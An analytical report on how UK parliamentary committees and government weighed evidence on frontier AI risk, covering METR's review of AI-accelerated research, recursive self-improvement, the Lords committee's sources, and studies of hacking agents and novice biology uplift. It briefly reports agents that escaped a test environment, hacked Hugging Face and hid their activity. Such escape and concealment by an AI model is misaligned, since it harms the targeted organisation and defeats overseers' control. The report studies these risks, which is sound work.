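In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated this as very weak evidence because employees had put little effort into their answers and faster individuals do not make a whole company faster by the same amount. A programmer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait a week for a training run to finish. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement,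 and that growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

None of this amounts to recursive self-improvement (RSI). People still directed the research at Anthropic and used AI mainly as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Mint's *AI could become ‘a danger to people’* reports that OpenAI had written in September that "Fully autonomous RSI is not happening today". The dispute is partly about definitions, since some companies use the term for any contribution by AI to the next model and others only for a process that runs without people. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that researchers had been using old models to help build new ones for years.

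The main question is whether the speed-up will sustain itself. For that to happen, each generation of AI would have to speed up work on the next by more than that work gets harder. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three successive generations would take unaided researchers 12, 24 and 48 months. If AI makes the researchers two, three and then four times as fast, the generations take 6, 8 and 12 months, so progress slows down even though AI helps more each time. If AI makes them two, six and then 24 times as fast, the generations take 6, 4 and 2 months, and people have less time to check each one. Progress doubles in the first generation in both cases, so measuring that doubling once can't distinguish them.

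METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But it was not confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the work.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research.

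Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, reports that the sceptics included David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, both competitors of Anthropic. Critics objected that the redactions caused a lack of rigour, or argued that spending on computing power was driving Anthropic's progress. METR's finding about training only partly answers the second objection, because a developer also needs computing power for experiments and to run its AI assistants. The essay argues that using AI as an ingredient in making better AI, which it calls "weak recursion", is an old practice and differs from letting AI control the work. Its author supports laws against letting AI control the work.

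According to UA.News, AISI also told Burnham that several authorities and AI companies were warning that the technology might already be crossing safety thresholds. Anthropic's safety policy includes one such threshold, for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Shortly before METR published its findings, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet that definition. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) suggests that the warning came late. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

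### From "highly uncertain" to "tipping point"

Burnham read out both of AISI's statements that it was "highly uncertain", but his own language was stronger. He told MPs "We're at the tipping point", beyond which AI could become "a technology that creates significant harm". The press release from 10 Downing Street said the world was only "approaching" a tipping point, and used the term differently, to mean the moment when AI can improve itself without human direction. AI could cause serious harm through cyber attacks long before it could build its own successor, so evidence for one tipping point is not necessarily evidence for the other.

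A tipping point also implies a sudden change that is hard to reverse. AISI's warning that capabilities could outpace oversight is consistent with that, but also with a gap that widens slowly and that governments could later close. The press release leaves out AISI's uncertainty and states that models are advancing "much faster than anyone expected", a claim that does not appear in the passages Burnham read out.

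The headlines mostly reflected the Prime Minister's account. The headline of Self's *Burnham* (2026), an article for Politics.co.uk, said AI was "nearing" a dangerous tipping point. PoliticsHome and The Straits Times used the warning that AI could outgrow human control, which is close to AISI's conclusion but omits its caveat. ITPro's headline was the strongest, saying that AI "could soon operate without human control". AISI had said that self-improvement was closer, but the published quotations do not include the word "soon". IBTimes UK included "highly uncertain" in its article but not in its headline.

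Burnham may have had good reason to leave out the caveats outside the committee room. A Prime Minister trying to persuade other governments to act has to be brief, and uncertainty about a severe danger can justify precautions. But MPs who want to check his claims against the evidence will find AISI's wording more useful than his.

### What Burnham announced

Burnham said he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. He admitted that he "had to be persuaded" to give the AI minister a seat in the Cabinet and was now relieved that he had. He also set out four safeguards for which he wanted international agreement:

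- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks;
- AI serves the public, in fields such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The Prime Minister wants the G20 countries to adopt these objectives as a "Manchester Compact" at their summit in the city on 27 and 28 November 2027. The Commons business committee had asked for the government's G20 objectives within three months, and he supplied them 12 days after its report. He accepted that waiting until the summit to respond would be too late. If AISI's five-month doubling time holds, models will by the summit be able to complete cyber tasks about five times as long as they could when he spoke.

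The first safeguard is a goal, and AISI had just told Burnham there was no reliable evidence that current techniques would achieve it for much more capable systems. The obvious fallback is to limit how capable systems become, or where companies may use them, until the techniques improve, but his four points include no such limit. The third would let experts check developers' work but would not give anyone the power to stop a release.

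At home, the government is relying on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Because a government department had just been attacked, the government said it would amend the bill to commit to reviewing whether it should also cover government services. The bill puts duties on organisations that attackers might target, and none of the measures in the press release would compel a frontier developer to do anything.

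Burnham had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on the Saturday before the session, and planned to call Sam Altman of OpenAI. He asked the companies to be open about their work. Stuart Harvey, chief executive of the software firm Datactic, told ITPro that developers were unlikely to open up voluntarily and that Britain should consider making transparency "a condition of operating here".

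Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. AISI is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

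## What kind of evidence did the committees rely on, and have their judgements held up?

In November 2026 Andy Burnham could read MPs a letter from an institute that had tested the kind of models the letter discussed. The Lords committee had no comparable evidence when it finished its passage on catastrophic risk in January 2024. The passage (paragraphs 130 to 142) has 16 footnotes (217 to 232), so it is short enough to check every source.

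### Sorting the Lords' footnotes

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee made 25 citations in those footnotes, counting each document once per footnote.

| Kind of source | Citations | What they are |
|---|---|---|
| Witness opinion | 12 | Five passages of testimony; seven citations of written submissions |
| Tests of models | 4 | The MIT classroom exercise, the ChemCrow chemistry study, and the agent tests by Kinniment and colleagues (twice) |
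| Government documents | 3 | An assessment of generative AI (twice) and cyber security guidance |
| Advocacy, think tanks, press and forum posts | 6 | Two campaigning or policy organisations, a paper on intelligence analysis, a defence website, a BBC story and a forum post |

Some of the classification is debatable. DSIT's submission and the answers from Angela McLean and Viscount Camrose could instead count as government sources, which would change the totals to nine opinions and six government sources. Tests would still account for four citations, which cover only three experiments.

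All six sources for the committee's forecast, in paragraph 131, are opinions. The experiments appear in the next two paragraphs, where the committee described how an attacker might use a model, but no footnote connects them to the forecast. The conclusions, in paragraphs 140 to 142, have no footnotes.

The committee relied on opinions without telling readers what they were based on. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI may have drawn on internal tests, but paragraph 131 mentions none. Relying on opinion was not a mistake in itself, because nobody can test a model that will not exist for another three years.

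The experiments were also weaker than the committee made them sound. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes its classroom exercise as "not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments". The students worked in three groups of three or four, each group sharing one computer, and could also use search engines on their own devices. The committee left out the paper's statement that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic.

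The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* says that it draws on research, intelligence, expert insights and open sources, but it does not say which findings came from which. It includes a scale for its probability words, on which "unlikely" means a 25% to 35% chance. The committee omitted this scale when it repeated the government's view that generative AI was "unlikely" to fully automate hacking by 2025, so most readers would probably not guess that officials were allowing for a chance of up to about one in three.

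### The rumour in footnote 222

The committee based its forecast of "much more advanced malicious activity" on a forum post from November 2023, "Possible OpenAI's Q* breakthrough". The post is mostly press extracts and social media messages about a rumour. Researchers at OpenAI had reportedly warned the company's board about a discovery that could solve school-level maths problems, and several of the people quoted were guessing from its name how it worked. Nothing in the post concerns cyber attacks or any other malicious use. Its summary adds that the story "was then refuted", but the OpenAI spokesperson it quotes had said only that an executive told staff about the media reports without commenting on their accuracy.

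The incidents of summer 2026 nevertheless showed that the committee's prediction was right. Footnote 222 was poor support for it, but the committee cited a much better source two footnotes later, in which Kinniment and colleagues warned that their tests gave little assurance about the next generation of models.

### The two Commons reports

The Commons science committee received more than 100 written submissions, and in its final report, published in May 2024, it recommended more testing of models' outputs. Few of its own sources were tests, however. The section on the pros and cons of AI, for example, has nine footnotes. Four cite submissions from the security firm NCC Group or the Financial Conduct Authority, three cite official publications or speeches, one cites a newspaper and one cites an investment firm's annual report. The lack of tests is less serious here than in a passage about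 mass deaths, because the section covers AI in general.

Of the first six footnotes in the 2026 report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, three cite testimony, one cites economic studies, one explains the committee's own calculation, and one cites a speech by the head of MI5.

However, the business committee also had evidence from the incidents, which are neither tests nor opinions. Unlike a test on a purpose-built server, a real break-in proves that an agent can attack a working organisation. But an incident does not show how often such attacks happen, and the public hears about one only if somebody notices and discloses it. The committee could therefore say with confidence that containment had failed, but not how likely it was to fail again.

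### Why so few tests reach a committee

Part of the explanation is what Parliament means by "evidence". *The webs of belief around 'evidence' in legislatures* (Geddes, 2020) examines how Commons select committees understand the word. A University of Edinburgh summary of the research, *What does evidence mean to MPs and officials* (2020), describes a "legalistic framework" within a political setting. Anything a witness formally tells or sends to a committee becomes evidence, much as it would in court. A professor's guess and a controlled experiment are both recorded as evidence, and nobody has to label which is which.

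Committees also find it hard in practice to work from the best available evidence, partly because this depends on who takes part. The later *Good Evidence* (Geddes, 2023) looks at how committees use evidence and proposes dividing evidence-gathering into submissions of information, hearings, and consultation with the public. Test results would arrive as submissions, so committees would still depend on somebody choosing to send them.

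Rose and Tyler, who study how policymakers use research, report that credibility was the most important factor in whether people in Parliament used a piece of evidence. They also report that MPs' staff interviewed for *The Role of Research in the UK Parliament* (Kenny, Rose and colleagues, 2017) wanted "killer facts" to illustrate their points. One example in the Lords report is Lyric Jain's figure that safeguards stopped only 15% of disinformation prompts. A number like that is easy to repeat in a debate without mentioning that its sample size is missing. Test results with wide error margins are harder to use this way, even though the margins make them more trustworthy.

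Politics can affect the use of evidence as much as the quality of the research does. *Evidence-informed or value-based?*, a study of how Parliament examined several laws, including those on the minimum wage and academy schools, argues that the subject, the parliamentary process and the political circumstances all affect how often people appeal to evidence. The study covered bills rather than inquiries, so it applies only loosely here, but it does suggest that AI safety attracts appeals to evidence partly because MPs have no settled party positions on it.

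Few test results were public at the time of the Lords report, and AISI published its first ones more than three months later. Some of the most relevant work may never be published. According to Professional Security's *AI safety report*, the international scientists' report commissioned by the UK found biological and chemical risks difficult to assess because much of the research is classified. The public record has since improved. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which would have been useful to the peers, compares models with PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols, among other measurements.

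Committees also depend on people with an interest in the answer, because those people know the most. Four of the seven citations of written submissions in the Lords passage are to Microsoft, Google or OpenAI. Two further citations are to work from the Alan Turing Institute, where the committee's specialist adviser, Michael Wooldridge, was a director. This shows how few organisations the committee could turn to, but does not imply that he influenced the citations.

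### Scoring the judgements of 2024

The table shows how well the evidence supported each of the Lords committee's main judgements and, separately, whether the judgement had held up as of early December 2026, because even a well-supported forecast can turn out wrong.

| Judgement in February 2024 | Support at the time | How it has turned out |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe is not likely within three years | Opinion | Right so far |
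| The immediate danger is existing crimes becoming easier | Many sources in agreement | Right but incomplete |
| Advanced cyber agents do not yet exist | One small study | Probably right then, out of date by 2026 |
| Models can explain how to obtain dangerous pathogens | A classroom exercise | Right about information; little proven effect in a laboratory |
| No agreed warning indicators exist | Testimony from the official best placed to know | Still largely true |

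The committee's three-year forecast expires on 2 February 2027. It will almost certainly prove right, because no publicly recorded harm from AI comes close to thousands of British deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage.

That outcome is weak evidence that the committee's reasoning was good. Suppose one expert had put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and another at 30%, which also counts as "unlikely" on the government's scale. Both would have expected three years without a catastrophe, with probabilities of 99% and 70%. Someone who trusted the two equally at the start should now favour the first by only about 59 to 41. The committee gave no number, so it is unclear which expert it would have agreed with.

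The judgement about immediate dangers had much broader support. Its footnote cites nine sources, including three witnesses, regulators and the government assessment, for the view that models would at first strengthen existing threats rather than create new ones. Criminals have used AI in that way. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were not working for a criminal, and no witness on the September panel had described a test in which a model attacked a real company on its own initiative. The nine sources may all have overlooked this possibility, although the committee had not ruled it out, since it listed loss of control among its general threats.

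The committee also hoped that concern about existential risk would decline. Rough reported in October 2026 that fears about uncontrollable superintelligence had instead led governments and major developers to discuss slowing AI development, though this does not show that the fears are correct. The forecast that existential risks are "highly likely" not to materialise within a decade cannot be confirmed before 2034.

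The Commons science committee set no period for its judgement on existential risk, which therefore cannot be scored.

### The cyber agents that did not yet exist

The Lords committee based this claim on *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), with supporting evidence from the Alan Turing Institute. The study reports 48 runs, one attempt by each of four agents at each of 12 tasks. When an agent refused a task, the researchers edited its answer so that it would continue, because they wanted to measure ability rather than willingness.

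In one run, the agent's task was to steal a volunteer student's university password with a fake email. It took more than a hundred steps, but researched a different person with the same name and used those details to personalise the email. The researchers concluded that their agents were "far from capable" of surviving and spreading on their own. That supports the committee's claim about the agents of the time, but not a forecast about the next three years. The main model dated from March 2023, so it was almost 11 months old when the committee published its report.

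Part of the claim went out of date almost immediately. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (2024), published in the same month as the Lords report, tested GPT-4 with documents to read, control of a web browser and a memory of its earlier actions. The agent exploited 11 of 15 security flaws without being told what they were. One type of attack took 38 steps. The agent was also able to find a flaw in a real website.

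The 73% success rate is the share of flaws that the agent hacked in at least one of five attempts. If all the flaws were equally hard, the agent could reach that score by succeeding in about 23% of attempts. But an attacker may not mind failing four times out of five if each attempt is cheap and nobody notices.

The two studies are compatible because Kinniment and colleagues tested a wide range of abilities, while the website researchers tested a single skill with better tools. The committee's scenario combined several abilities, and there is no evidence that any system had all of them in February 2024.

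By July 2026, 29 months later, agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. According to Rough, they also tried to hide what they were doing. Public accounts do not describe the agents improving themselves, and the damage was far from catastrophic. Still, much of the committee's second scenario had happened within the forecast period.

### What happened when novices tried the biology

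The committee attached a caveat about expertise, materials and facilities to its claim about dangerous pathogens. In 2023 nobody had tested whether a model would help a beginner with the physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) later tested this in a randomised trial.

Researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use the internet alone or with the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory, working on tasks that imitate the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Their only training was in safety and, before the trial, in how to use a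 chatbot. The people who marked the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The researchers' main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. The trial also offers a rare chance to compare expert forecasts with test results.

| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption before the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and practised forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
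| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The experts expected models to more than double the success rate. In the trial, one fewer person succeeded in the group with models, which is too small a difference to be evidence of harm or benefit. The experts were also too optimistic about beginners in general.

The trial had too few successes to show whether models help beginners. The true effect on the main measure could be anything from a cut of about three-quarters to an increase of 2.6 times, and the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants with models did better at growing cells, by 68.8% to 55.3%, though the gap fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. They were also more likely to reach each of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, except one.

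In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated a benefit of about 1.4 times for a typical task. The range was 0.74 to 2.62, so there may have been no benefit.

Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which helps to explain the modest effect. Watching someone handle cells may teach more than reading about it. Models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often produced wrong genetic sequences, and a beginner could not recognise the errors.

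Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect on work done at a computer. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets of questions that had expert scores. Almost 90% of participants said that safeguards caused them little difficulty. The study had only 57 participants, one group of ten answered most of the written questions, and some participants found test questions posted online.

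The difference between the studies supports the distinction the Lords committee drew. Models had become very good at the knowledge part of the problem, but about 95% of novices still failed at the practical part, even with a laboratory provided. The claim by Soice and colleagues that models would make pandemic agents widely accessible to untrained people looks too strong for the models of mid-2025.

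But the trial does not disprove it, because the chatbots in the classroom had also suggested paying a specialist laboratory to do the difficult steps, which Hong and colleagues did not test. They supplied the equipment and ingredients, which makes their test easier than a real attempt, but their participants were novices working alone, and a trained biologist might gain more from a chatbot. They warned against treating the result as a worst case for frontier models. The models they tested are now more than a year old, so the trial is open to the same objection as the committee's 2023 studies.

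The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board. The researchers reduced the scope for influence by registering their main measure in advance and their analysis plan before they knew which participants were in which group.

### Warning indicators, three years on

The best-supported judgement in the passage was McLean's statement that there were no agreed warning indicators for catastrophic AI risks. She was the government's chief scientific adviser, she explained what was missing, and the admission was unflattering to the government.

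It is now only partly true. AISI measures how long a cyber task models can complete, and developers such as Anthropic have set early-warning thresholds for their own models. These can indicate growing danger, but nobody has agreed the level at which a government should act. According to Professional Security, the international scientists' report found that risk tolerance was "often left up to AI developers and deployers". The first of the ten gaps listed in the Commons business committee's 2026 report is the lack of defined harms and risk thresholds.

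The biology trial shows why setting such a level will be difficult. Ministers might, for example, have decided in 2024 to act if models doubled a novice's chance of completing the core laboratory tasks. The result of Hong and colleagues' trial, the largest of its kind, is consistent with models having doubled that chance, left it unchanged or reduced it. Ministers would have needed either a much larger trial or a rule about what to do when the evidence is inconclusive.
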